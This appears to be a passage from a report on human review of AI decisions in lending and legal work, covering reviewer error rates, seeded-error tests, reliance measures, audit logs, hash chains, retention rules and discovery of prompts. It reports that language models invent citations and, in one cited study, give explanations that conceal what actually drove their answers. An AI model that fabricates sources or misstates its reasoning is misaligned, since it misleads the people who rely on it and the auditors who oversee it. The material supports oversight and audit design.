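The simplest answer is to hire more reviewers. If each can spend 1,500 hours a year on cases, the court needs three to four more. At an assumed $100 an hour, the extra time would cost $505,000 a year, or about $17 per case. If careful review caught all of the roughly 1,200 seriously defective judgments a year, each would cost about $420 to prevent. Review would miss some, but the court might think it worthwhile even at twice that cost, since a wrongful judgment can cost a debtor much more in lost wages.

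Sampling takes less time but protects fewer people. A random 28 percent of cases would include only about 340 of the 1,200 serious defects. Software could find more by picking the cases most likely to be defective, as the discovery system does with uncertain documents, but nobody would open the files of people whose defects it missed. The court could estimate how many defects the software misses by carefully reviewing a random sample of the cases it passed. Reviewing 500 would take about 118 hours and would help only the defendants in the sample.

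The court could also narrow the task. Of the seven requirements in the Los Angeles study, only three can bar a judgment: the filing deadline, the sworn declaration and the record of who has owned the debt. Staff could check those carefully and rely on software for the rest. A bank might give the longest reviews to applicants just below the cut-off, because correcting one phone bill could raise a score of 590 above 620 but probably not a score of 480. In the EU, the bank would still need a legal basis for refusing the other applicants with little human involvement.

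Reviewers also have less to check when the software does less. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes how New Jersey's public defender's office tried language models and ran into invented material, incomplete answers and trouble with legal nuance. A search tool that returns existing documents can't invent a case. The lawyer still has to write the argument, but only has to check whether each document is relevant.

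### The verification-value paradox

In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Yuvaraj (2025) argues that checking AI output in law often takes so long that using AI saves almost nothing. The net value of an AI tool is the time and money it saves minus the time and money spent checking its output. Lawyers must check everything by hand because language models produce false statements and don't show how they reached them, and because lawyers have strict duties to the court. As the tool does more work, the checking increases to match, so the net value is "often negligible".

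In *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), Yuvaraj calls this a hypothesis and doesn't measure how long checking takes. Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* illustrates it with a model that does ten hours of legal research almost instantly but produces 25 citations, which could easily take eight hours or more to check.

That comparison counts some work twice. A lawyer who did the research himself would also have to read the cases, and the ten hours presumably include that reading. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) makes a similar objection from a practitioner's point of view, arguing that lawyers already have to verify junior colleagues' memos and expert reports. A lawyer replying below the article points out that AI adds work, because it can take a long time to establish that a case doesn't exist, and lawyers must also look for cases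 that the model left out.

Both points matter for the brief with 14 citations. Suppose that without AI the lawyer spends four hours finding cases, four reading them and two writing. With AI, he gets a draft in an hour but still spends four hours reading the cases. Replacing two bad citations takes another hour. If he spends two hours looking for cases the model missed, the total is eight hours and he saves two. If he doesn't trust the model's search and repeats it in full, the search takes four hours instead of two and he saves nothing. On these figures, the paradox holds when he has to repeat the whole search.

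The Los Angeles trial measured this for a different kind of work, and its times included the students' checking. Students with the assistant were 34 percent faster at checking the last payment date and filing deadline, and about 30 percent faster on the debtor's address, the balance and the sworn declaration. All four tasks involve searching many pages for a particular fact, which a reader can confirm quickly once the software has found it. The saving was only 7 percent for proof that the debtor had agreed to the debt, where students already knew where to look, and 18 percent for the chain of ownership, which takes more reasoning. Neither difference was statistically significant.

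So AI can save time even after checking, at least when an answer is hard to find and easy to confirm. Some of the time saved may have come from checking too little, because the students accepted a few wrong recommendations. The advantage also shrinks when the right answer is that something is missing. One quotation can show that a sworn declaration exists, but the reviewer has to go through the whole file to confirm that there isn't one. A lawyer who wants to be sure that no recent case contradicts his argument faces the same problem.

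The loan officer can't confirm the prediction behind the 590 this way, but a quotation with a link can save her the same kind of searching when she checks the facts used to make it.

A lawyer could also spend less time checking if he knew where his tool makes mistakes. The ABA's opinion on generative AI allows less verification when earlier testing provides a reasonable basis for relying on the results. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that most lawyers have no such evidence for the task they are doing. A tool that copies quotations accurately may still overstate what a case decided, and its performance can change without a change of name. Without a test on similar work, the lawyer must check everything or accept a risk he can't estimate.

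## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

A bank can find out how well its officers review the software's recommendations, but their override rate won't show it. That rate counts good and bad overrides together, so an officer who corrects errors can have the same rate as one who introduces them.

### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Suppose software makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and gets 50 wrong. Reviewer A corrects 30 of the errors but also overturns 19 correct recommendations. Reviewer B reverses 49 recommendations at random. Since 5 percent of the recommendations are wrong, B will correct about 2.5 errors on average and overturn about 46.5 correct recommendations.

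| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 49 | 49 |
| Errors corrected | 30 | about 2.5 |
| Correct recommendations overturned | 19 | about 46.5 |
| Errors left | 39 | about 94 |

Without any review, 50 errors would remain. A removes 11 of them on balance, while B adds 44.

Acceptance rates have the same weakness. A New York State Bar Association report advises legal aid organisations to track the share of AI outputs that staff accept on first review. *From Process to Evidence* points out that a high share could mean that the tool is reliable or that reviewers are lenient. Researchers use similar figures, which also do not measure whether the AI's advice was right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that eight reported how often people agreed with the AI and eight reported how often people changed their minds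 after seeing its advice.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate how often a person follows advice she disagrees with from how well she chooses when to follow it. A perfect reviewer who could override only 49 cases would leave one error. Reviewer A leaves 39, so nearly all of A's shortfall comes from picking the wrong cases, and telling A to override more often wouldn't fix it. Guo and colleagues compare reviewers with the best result anyone could achieve with the available information, which is a fairer benchmark than perfection. For an officer who sees only the 590 and the cut-off, that best result may be no better than the software's alone. Her poor results would then be a reason to change what her screen shows rather than to retrain her.

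### When review reduces errors

Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its correct recommendations that she overturns. In *N* cases, the software alone makes *eN* errors. The reviewer removes *ecN* of them and adds (1 − *e*)*fN* new ones. Review therefore reduces errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

For Reviewer A, *e* is 0.05, *c* is 30/50, or 0.6, and *f* is 19/950, or 0.02. The left side is 0.03 and the right side is 0.019, so A passes. A reviewer who overrides at random has equal *c* and *f*, so helps only if the software is wrong more than half the time.

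In yes-or-no cases, this condition means more than half of the overrides must be right. About 61 percent of A's overrides are right, compared with 5 percent of B's. When there are more than two possible answers, a reviewer can notice a mistake and still replace it with another. The clerk in the Louisiana case found invented quotations, but the next draft contained new ones. For a brief, *c* should count only the errors that are gone from the final version.

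*Keeping an Eye on AI* treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which *c* is the hit rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. A reviewer can raise *c* by objecting to more cases, but *f* will usually rise too. Better information can raise *c* without raising *f*. A bank therefore needs both numbers to know whether a change has helped.

The condition is harder to meet when the software is more accurate. This is what happens to 1,000 cases if A's *c* and *f* stay the same:

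| System's error rate | Errors without review | Errors after A's review | Highest *f* at which A still helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 96 | 15% |
| 5% | 50 | 39 | 3.2% |
| 1% | 10 | about 24 | 0.6% |

A's review stops helping when the model's error rate falls below about 3.2 percent, because a better model leaves fewer errors for A to fix and more correct recommendations for A to change by mistake.

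A's *c* might also fall as errors become rarer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage search in which people missed four times as many targets when the share of bags containing one dropped from 50 to 1 percent. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same tendency. Reading a loan file is a different task, but a bank that improves its model should test its officers again.

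All this assumes that every error costs the same. If leaving an error in place costs *L* and overturning a correct recommendation costs *K*, the condition becomes

*e* × *c* × *L* > (1 − *e*) × *f* × *K*.

At an error rate of 1 percent, A corrects six errors and creates about 20. The review is still worthwhile if leaving an error in place does more than 3.3 times as much harm as creating one. That could easily be true of the Los Angeles court's default judgments, where a missed defect can cost a debtor wages.

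For the bank's refusals, wrongly overturning a decision costs more than wrongly upholding it, because a default costs the bank six times as much as turning away a good borrower. An officer who approved applicants with a score of 590 at random would be right five times in six and still lose the bank money, because she needs to be right more than six times in seven to make a profit. The bank should therefore calculate *c* and *f* separately for refusals and approvals.

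The harm from a false flag also depends on how the reviewer responds to it. *From Process to Evidence* describes a test of citation-checking software in which the tool that found the most planted errors caught 83 percent of them, but flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones. A lawyer who deleted everything it flagged would remove more good citations than bad. If he looked up each one instead, he would lose only a few minutes to a false flag.

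### Three ways to measure *c* and *f*

A seeded error is a known mistake placed among a reviewer's cases to see whether she catches it. The bank could take a file that staff have checked thoroughly, add a stranger's phone bill, and put the file in an officer's queue with the resulting recommendation to refuse. It could then estimate *c* from the share of seeded errors the officer corrects, and *f* from her decisions on checked files with correct recommendations.

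*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tests software, but its design would also suit a bank or law firm that wants to test human reviewers. The researchers made four copies of each scientific paper. One was clean, to measure false alarms, and the others each contained four errors that ranged from subtle to blatant. They kept the number per copy low because real papers probably have few errors. In the brief with 14 citations, a nonexistent case would be a blatant error, and a real quotation with one word changed would be a subtle one.

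Some of the seeded errors should be omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and together they caught 93. The seven they all missed were passages Litvak had deleted. Omissions are hard for human reviewers too, and the bank could test whether its reviewers notice them by removing the hospital letter from a credit-file summary while leaving it in the file.

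The officer should take the test in her ordinary queue, with her ordinary time limit. An officer who finds every seeded phone bill when she has 15 minutes per file may miss most of them when she has 40 seconds. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked short financial briefs, some with one wrong figure. It caught about a third of the errors when it could look up only one line of a company's accounts, and all of them when it had nine lookups.

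A seeded error must never take effect. The bank can use invented applicants, so no real person receives a refusal. A law firm that plants false citations needs someone other than the reviewer to list them and remove them before filing.

Blind second review finds errors that nobody planted. A second officer decides the same case without seeing the recommendation or the first officer's decision, and a third settles any disagreement. For Reviewer A, the bank could recheck all 49 overrides and a random 200 of the 951 acceptances. That sample would contain about four missed errors, which is consistent with anywhere from about five to 48 among all 951, so *c* could be anywhere from 38 to 85 percent. Seeded errors give a more precise figure for the same effort, but only for the kinds of mistake the bank thought to plant.

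The third method is to have officers decide some randomly chosen cases without the recommendation. A reviewer's *c* and *f* show whether she improves on the software, but she might do even better without it. The trial with law students for the Los Angeles court included this comparison, and a bank could do the same with its own staff.

### How many seeded errors are enough

Suppose an officer catches all 60 seeded errors. Her true miss rate could still be about 5 percent. If she misses a share *m* of errors, her chance of catching 60 in a row is (1 − *m*)<sup>60</sup>. The highest miss rate that the result leaves plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 0.05:

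*m* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/60</sup> ≈ 0.049.

When a reviewer catches every seeded error, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on their miss rate is roughly three divided by the number of seeded errors. By the exact calculation, a reviewer who catches ten out of ten could still have a miss rate as high as 26 percent. Ruling out a miss rate above 1 percent, at the same confidence, requires 299 seeded errors with none missed.

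Estimating *f* also requires a large sample, because small values matter. At an error rate of 5 percent, A's review stops helping once *f* exceeds 3.2 percent. If A reviewed 60 clean files and overturned none, *f* could still be 4.9 percent, above that limit. A would have to review at least 94 clean files without a wrong override to establish that *f* is below the limit.

If one file in 50 contained a seeded error, 60 errors would require 3,000 files. An officer who reads 32 a day would need 94 working days. Ten officers could finish in about two weeks, but the bank would learn only their combined rate, and one careless officer could go unnoticed among nine good ones. Seeding more errors per day would speed this up, but errors would then be more common than they are in real work.

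### Measures of appropriate reliance

Researchers call it appropriate reliance when people follow good advice and reject bad advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, measure it by asking for a decision before and after the advice. Without the first answer, nobody can tell whether the advice changed the person's mind or confirmed what she already thought. They count only cases where the first answer and the advice differ:

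| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

*Relative AI reliance* is the number of cases in the first row divided by the total in the first two rows. *Relative self-reliance* is the number in the third row divided by the total in the last two rows. A perfect reviewer scores 1 on both.

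Schemmer and colleagues tested this on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. By design, the AI was wrong on half of the reviews they saw. Without explanations, participants switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one 30 percent of the time (an AI-reliance score of 0.30) and from a right answer to the AI's wrong one 28 percent of the time (a self-reliance score of 0.72). These similar rates suggest that participants mostly kept their first answers whatever the quality of the advice, although Schemmer and colleagues take the self-reliance score as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. When the AI highlighted the words behind its verdict, the rates were 39 and 31 percent, a slight improvement for which the evidence is borderline.

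A single combined score would hide such patterns. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The improvement came from following correct advice more often, so it would not have helped a bank that wanted its officers to catch more errors.

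Schemmer's measures leave out cases where the person and the AI make the same mistake, such as when both miss that the phone bill belongs to a stranger. The *c* in the earlier condition includes these cases, so a bank should measure *c* as well. Asking people for an answer before they see the AI's recommendation also changes their behaviour, as the X-ray experiment with veterinary radiologists found, so the results may not apply to officers who see the recommendation straight away. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, so the scores from those studies are a poor benchmark for experienced staff.

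### Reviewers who recognise the test

Airports have long used seeded cases to test security officers. Threat image projection adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to pictures of real baggage and records whether the officer notices them. Under EU rules, officers at many airports must retrain and pass a test before they resume screening if they miss too many of these images.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 officers at one European airport to rate 600 of these images. The airport's officers normally caught 88 percent of them. But 34 percent of the images looked wrong, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe or a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. An officer who has learned to spot fakes may score well and still miss a real weapon. A bank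 would have the same problem if every seeded phone bill had the same format or an absurd name. Seeded errors copied from real mistakes in old files would be harder to recognise as fakes.

Seeded cases can also improve the performance they are supposed to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10 percent of the ordinary displays. Students found more of these rare Ts when the researchers added known cases, each followed by feedback. In a second experiment with two targets, the benefit for each target depended on how often it appeared among the known cases. Officers who often see seeded phone bills may similarly get better at finding phone bills but no better at finding a missing hospital letter. The bank would then overestimate how many errors they catch in general.

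If the main aim is to catch more errors, having two people review each case is an alternative to inserting known cases. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting known cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan.

### Refused loans

Nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so repayment records cover the refusals an officer overrides but not the ones she accepts. The bank therefore can't calculate *c* or *f* from these records.

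We can judge a reviewer's decision against the facts she could have obtained that day if the question is whether a phone bill in the file belongs to a stranger. But if she decides that three missed payments during a hospital stay are no sign of future trouble, she is making a prediction, which we can't judge that way.

To test her predictions, the bank could have officers record their decisions on a random group of applicants below the cut-off, then lend to the whole group regardless. On the earlier figures, each loan at a score of 590 would lose about $167 on average. The bank would need roughly 1,800 loans, at an expected loss of $300,000, for an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a default rate of one in six from the break-even rate of one in seven. Comparing individual officers would take more loans. The results could take years, and every default would harm a borrower as well as the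 bank. The bank could avoid deliberate losses by comparing lenient officers with strict ones, as researchers have done with bail judges, but it would have to assign files to officers at random.

### Legal questions without an agreed answer

A test can establish whether a cited case exists, but good lawyers can disagree about whether the case supports an argument. A test that treats one lawyer's opinion as the correct answer will count some sound judgments as mistakes. If the answer key is wrong about 2 percent of the correct recommendations, a perfect reviewer will appear to have an *f* of 2 percent, the same as Reviewer A's.

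*From Process to Evidence* suggests allowing several standards of correctness, from answers agreed by a whole practice community to private standards set by a single firm. A firm could have three lawyers judge each point separately and score reviewers only on the points where all three agree. This would measure how well reviewers check facts and clear points of law, but not how well they handle close questions, which may decide the case.

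### Tests in courts and firms

*From Process to Evidence* finds a solid body of evidence in only one area of legal technology, document review in lawsuits. Lawyers label a sample of a fixed set of documents and measure how many of the relevant ones the software found, and courts have accepted such results for more than a decade. This method measures the software rather than its reviewer, and it doesn't transfer easily to a brief, which isn't a sample from a larger set. For generative tools, the paper finds no comparable evidence on how often they fail or how often people notice the failures.

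The Los Angeles trial comes closer to testing review itself, but its reviewers were law students, so the court still doesn't know *c* and *f* for its own attorneys.

Regulators could ask for these figures. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), expects organisations to log each override and the reasons for it, and to document sample sizes and acceptable error rates when they test a system. The ICO's *Human review* mentions "mystery shopping", in which organisations deliberately give reviewers misleading information, but only as an option. The reasons in an override log would help a bank tell Reviewer A from Reviewer B, but the log wouldn't include the 20 errors that A accepted.

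## Keeping a record that can be audited

An override log leaves out the errors that a reviewer accepted. To find those, someone has to be able to reconstruct any decision. An audit trail is a time-ordered record that lets an outsider do this. The documentation component of the OCC's framework has the same aim. The outsider could be an examiner, a judge or the refused applicant's lawyer, and may be examining the decision two years later, after the officer has left and the bank has replaced the model.

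### What to record

The outsider needs the input data as it stood on the day of the decision, because a credit file can change every month. They also need to know which version of the model ran, which prompt (the instructions sent to a language model) it received, which documents the software retrieved, and exactly what the model produced. Finally, they need to know what the reviewer's screen showed and for how long, what she decided and why, and whether she had the authority to decide otherwise.

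For the applicant who scored 590, an invented record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case and time | Application 48213, opened at 10:14:07 and decided at 10:17:19 on 9 November 2026 |
| Input data | Application form; 55-page credit file received that morning, with a stored copy |
| Scoring model | Version 3.2; cut-off of 620, set by the credit committee in March |
| Summary model | Supplier, model name and dated version; prompt template 12; settings |
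| Retrieved sources | Lending policy, section 4.2; credit file, pages 2, 3 and 31 |
| Output | Score of 590; recommendation to refuse; full text of the summary |
| What the officer saw | Score, recommendation and summary from the start; she opened pages 1 to 4 of the file |
| Decision | Refuse, as recommended |
| Reason she entered | "Below cut-off. Phone account unpaid for seven months." |
| Authority | Officer 117, who may approve personal loans up to $25,000 and order a rescore |

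An auditor who has never met the officer can see from this that she gave the phone account as a reason but didn't open page 31, where the phone company's record has its customer's address. If the letter about the hospital stay is on page 47, the auditor can compare the stored summary with the file and see that the summary left it out. And since the officer could have ordered a rescore, she can't say that she had no power to correct the mistake. The auditor couldn't learn any of this from a record that contained only "590, refuse, confirmed".

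The software can fill in everything except the reason. If typing the reason takes a minute, an officer who reviews 32 files a day spends 32 minutes on it, about as long as two proper reviews.

The record for the brief can be simpler in one respect. A misquotation is wrong whichever model wrote it, and the court's opinion will still be in the legal databases in two years, so the model's settings matter less than the check. The entry for one of the 14 citations might be:

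| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Text checked | Draft 5, citation 9 |
| Claim in the draft | A court "must" consider the tenant's hardship |
| Source opened | Full opinion in a legal database, 15:02 to 15:21 |
| Does the case exist? | Yes |
| Does the quotation match? | No; the opinion has "may" |
| Does the case support the point? | Only partly |
| Action | Lawyer corrected the quotation and weakened the sentence in draft 6 |
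| Second check | Same lawyer compared draft 6 with the opinion at 15:40 |
| Authority | Lawyer who will sign the brief |
| Version filed | Draft 6, with no changes since the second check |

The second check and the version filed are the entries that would have exposed the unreviewed second draft in the Louisiana case.

### The BankGPT complaint

These records cover single decisions, but an investigator may also need the history of the system, which is the subject of *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026). In the paper's invented example, a bank deploys a chatbot called BankGPT to answer customers' questions about mortgages, while loan officers keep formal authority over lending. The bank has further trained a supplier's language model on old customer-service conversations and its own mortgage policies. Months later, a customer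 complains that he followed the chatbot's guidance, but the bank's underwriters then told him the mortgage it recommended was unsuitable for his income.

The bank has to find out which version was answering customers that day, what prompt and settings it used, who approved its release, and whether anyone made an emergency change. In many organisations, that information is spread across engineers' tools, configuration files and email threads.

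Ojewale and colleagues propose a single log with three layers. In the first, small pieces of code attached to the existing software report events such as the end of a training run or a change to a prompt. People add their own entries when they approve a release, waive a control or vouch for something, such as the licence for a dataset, and they must give a reason and say what the entry covers. The second layer stores the events in order, and the third lets an auditor search them. The investigator of the BankGPT complaint could then find every event logged for the chatbot around that date. She would still have to interview staff and analyse other logs to learn why this customer got bad advice, because the log shows the order of events but not their causes.

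Every event has the same basic fields, including the time, the person or program responsible, and identifiers for the model, the data and the deployment. None of these fields records what a reviewer saw or how long she looked. But the design lets an industry add required fields, so a lender could add the rows in the loan record above.

The design also lets suppliers that won't share their logs publish a signed reference to a log entry, along with a few harmless details such as a version number. If the supplier of the bank's scoring model did this for each release, the bank could at least tell that the model had changed.

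The researchers built a small open-source version to show that the idea is practical. For each exchange with a model, it logs the time taken, a hash (a kind of fingerprint) of the question and of the answer, and, optionally, a short preview of the text. With the default settings, the bank could establish that BankGPT sent an answer at 14:05, but it couldn't read the answer. If the customer had saved a copy, the bank could check whether its fingerprint matched, although a single extra space would prevent a match. To investigate the complaint properly, the bank would have to store the text separately under tighter access controls, as the paper suggests. The paper doesn't test whether real auditors reach better conclusions with such a log, and leaves that to future research.

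### How a hash chain exposes a change

An audit trail is of little use if the bank can edit it after a complaint arrives. The usual protection is a hash chain, which makes later edits detectable without preventing them.

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code. The one in the open-source version, SHA-256, gives a code of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same text always gives the same code, changing one comma gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. To build the chain, the software does the following:

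1. It joins the first record to a fixed starting value, hashes the two together, and stores the result with the record.
2. It joins the second record to the first record's hash, hashes those together, and stores that result.
3. It continues in the same way, so that

*h<sub>n</sub>* = *H*(record *n*, *h*<sub>*n*−1</sub>),

where *H* is the hash function and *h<sub>n</sub>* is the hash stored with record *n*. Each hash therefore depends on every record before it. An auditor checks the log by repeating the calculation from the start and comparing the results with the stored hashes.

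In a simplified example, each record is just the number of seconds an officer had a file open. Starting from a hash of zero, the system calculates each new hash by multiplying the previous one by 31, adding the new record, and keeping the last three digits. The first three files were open for 4, 310 and 95 seconds.

| File | Original record | Original hash | Altered record | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
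| 1 | 4 | 004 | 840 | 840 |
| 2 | 310 | 434 | 310 | 350 |
| 3 | 95 | 549 | 95 | 945 |

A manager wants to hide the four-second review, so he changes 4 to 840, which is 14 minutes. The auditor's calculation now gives 840 for the first file, but the stored hash is 004. If the manager replaces that hash too, the check fails at the second file instead, where the calculation gives 350 and the log has 434. He has to replace every hash from the altered record to the end. (This toy function is easy to cheat, since 1,004 seconds would give the same hash as 4. With SHA-256, nobody knows how to find such a substitute.)

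Replacing every hash is only hard for someone who can't write to the rest of the log. A manager who controls the whole log can rerun the program from the altered record, and an ordinary computer can recalculate a million hashes in seconds. The rebuilt log will pass the auditor's check because its hashes are consistent with each other. He can also delete the newest records, because the shortened chain will still pass. Ojewale and colleagues claim too much when they say that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the trail, because the log's owner could have done either without failing the check.

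The solution is to lodge a hash with someone the bank doesn't control. If the bank sends its latest hash to an outside timestamping service every evening, the service holds 549. The rebuilt chain ends in 945, so the auditor knows that someone has changed the log, though not which record. The service receives only one code a day, which reveals nothing useful about the applicants. The paper mentions outside timestamping as a way to strengthen some versions of the log, but it seems closer to a necessity for a bank that may have to defend its records against a suspicious applicant.

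The manager can still rewrite anything recorded since the last hash went out, so an hourly hash is safer than a daily one. The chain also preserves any errors the software recorded, such as wrong times from a faulty timer.

### How long to keep it

The EU's AI Act, US credit law and US securities law all set minimum periods, and they differ a lot.

| Rule | Who keeps the records | Main records | Minimum period |
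|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 19 | Provider of a high-risk system | Automatic logs under its control | Six months |
| AI Act, Article 26(6) | Deployer of a high-risk system | Automatic logs under its control | Six months |
| Regulation B | US lender | Application, information used to evaluate it, notice of the decision, reasons | 25 months after the notice; usually 12 for business credit |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | US broker-dealer | Business communications and any approvals of them | Three years |
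| SEC Rule 17a-4 | US broker-dealer | Core transaction and account ledgers | Six years |

Article 12 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The recorded events must help people identify risks and major changes and monitor how the system works. For remote biometric identification, the article lists what the logs must contain at a minimum, including the identity of the people who verified a match. It sets no such minimum for credit scoring, so a log could comply without showing who reviewed the score of 590 or how long they spent on it.

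Articles 19 and 26(6) require logs to be kept for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other laws, especially on personal data, can change this period. Banks keep these logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires. For credit scoring, these logging duties are among those postponed to December 2027.

Six months would be a very short time to keep records of a refused loan. Regulation B requires a US lender to keep a consumer's application for 25 months after notifying her of the decision, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in *Record retention*. If the lender learns that it is under investigation, or the applicant sues, it has to keep the records until the matter ends. But an applicant has five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so a bank that deletes everything in month 26 complies with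 the retention rule and may still be unable to explain its decision in court in year four.

A lender that uses a human reviewer may have to keep more records. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.12* allows a lender to keep only the application details it entered into a computer if it decides mechanically from those details alone. This exception doesn't apply when an officer reads the file, because the lender must keep any other recorded information used to evaluate the application. Read narrowly, that requirement covers the pages the officer relied on but not the pages she never opened, so the safest course is to keep the whole file, including the unopened pages an auditor would most want to see.

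Rule 17a-4, from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, goes furthest in regulating how firms store records. Broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers or themselves, once had to keep electronic records in a format that nobody could rewrite or erase. The SEC says an alternative took effect in 2023. The eCFR's current text, *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, allows a system that keeps a complete, time-stamped trail of every change and deletion, identifies who made each one where applicable, and can recreate the original record. The rule doesn't mention hash chains, and a hash chain alone wouldn't satisfy the alternative because it can reveal that someone changed a record but can't restore the original.

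If a broker sends a client an email that a language model drafted, the firm has to keep the email and any approval of it for three years. The rule that requires this doesn't mention the prompt. A firm could argue that a prompt isn't a communication, but storing it costs much less than losing that argument to an examiner.

None of these rules covers the lawyer's citation check, so he would keep that record mainly for his own protection.

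### Clicks, reasons and reruns

A log proves that someone clicked "confirm", but not that they thought about the case. Time on screen is better evidence that an officer didn't review a file than that she did. Nobody reads a 55-page file in four seconds, but an officer who had it open for 14 minutes may have read it closely or left her desk. Officers who know that a manager checks the times can also leave files open for longer. A record of the pages she opened is better evidence of review, and a written reason that mentions a detail from page 31 is better still, unless she copied it from the summary. None of these records shows whether officers catch mistakes, so the bank still needs tests with seeded errors.

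The log may also contain the model's explanation of its answer, which an auditor has no more reason to trust than the officer does. Ojewale and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Miles Turpin and colleagues, who gave language models multiple-choice questions after examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A), but their explanations gave other reasons and didn't mention the pattern. Newer models may do better, but an auditor still can't tell whether an explanation is accurate just by reading it, so the explanation should be filed as part of the output, not as the cause of the decision.

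Changing the input gives better evidence. The auditor can remove the phone bill and run the scoring model again. If the score rises from 590 to 640, the bill had lowered it by 50 points, even if the bank recorded a different reason.

An auditor can reproduce a conventional scoring model's score by running the same version on the same data. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so a second run with the same prompt may produce a different summary. Turning the randomness down helps, but small differences in how the supplier's computers group and round their calculations can still change the text. The supplier may also have withdrawn the old version before the audit.

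Suppose the bank didn't store the summary and wants to know whether it mentioned the hospital letter. The bank runs the model ten times, and every summary mentions the letter. The model could still leave it out in as many as 26 percent of runs, by the same calculation that applies to a reviewer who catches all ten seeded errors. Even a precise rate wouldn't show whether the summary on the officer's screen that morning mentioned the letter.

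The CFPB's comments let a lender discard the paper copy of a document if its computer can regenerate all the relevant information promptly. That is sensible for a form letter that software fills in from stored fields, but relying on it for a summary written by a language model would be a mistake. The lender has to store that summary word for word.

Rule 17a-4 deals with a similar problem in an older kind of software. Broker-dealers run reports to find unusual activity in customers' accounts. If a broker-dealer has changed its system and can't reproduce an old report in its original format, it may run the old data through the new system, but it has to attach an explanation of each change that affected the report. If it can't reproduce the report at all, it has to give the regulator the settings it used at the time. A bank could take the same approach with its language models, as long as nobody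 treats the regenerated text as the original.

### Personal data in the log

A log detailed enough to reconstruct the refusal contains the applicant's debts, her address and perhaps her hospital stay. It also records an employee's working day to the second. Ojewale and colleagues recommend keeping as little personal content as possible, storing data about an exchange in preference to its text, and logging who looks at the log. They also warn against using logs as an excuse to watch workers or users.

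This advice conflicts with the purpose of the loan record. Without the text of the summary, an auditor can't see that it left out the hospital letter. A bank can reduce the conflict by storing the sensitive text separately and putting only its hash in the chain. When the retention period ends, the bank deletes the text, and the chain still passes the check because the hash remains.

Hashing doesn't hide short facts well, though. If credit scores run from 300 to 850, there are only 551 possibilities, and anyone who obtains the hash of a score can hash all 551 and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to each item before hashing prevents this, provided the bank keeps the number secret and deletes it along with the text.

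A court can also overrule a deletion schedule. In May 2025, a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users or privacy laws required it to delete. Katten's *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026) reports that the district judge upheld the order over OpenAI's objection that it would have to keep billions of conversations. A bank that promises applicants it will delete their data after a fixed period should therefore allow for court-ordered exceptions.

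### Who can demand the prompts

In US civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. The law firm Katten says courts generally treat prompts and outputs like any other electronic record. Storing them on a supplier's computers makes little difference, because a user who can log in and export a chat history probably controls it.

Attorney-client privilege and the work-product rule don't cover a bank's ordinary loan records. The privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, and the work-product rule protects material prepared for litigation. If the applicant with the 590 score sues for discrimination, her lawyer can probably obtain the record of the refusal, the prompt template and the summary.

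The best-known ruling of 2026 is *United States v. Heppner*, from a federal court in New York. The former chief executive of a financial services company, facing fraud charges, had used the consumer version of Claude to research the law and organise his defence. Some of what he typed came from his lawyers. Agents seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges, and in February Judge Jed Rakoff held that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection covered them. According to Mondaq's *Are Your Conversations With AI Shielded From Discovery?*, he rejected privilege mainly because Claude isn't a lawyer and its supplier's terms allowed the supplier to keep and disclose what users typed. The defence lawyers also conceded that they hadn't told their client to use Claude, which counted against work-product protection. Mondaq's *Is Your AI Chat History Discoverable?* points out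 that the ruling didn't decide whether either protection would apply to a closed business system that uses prompts only for the customer's benefit.

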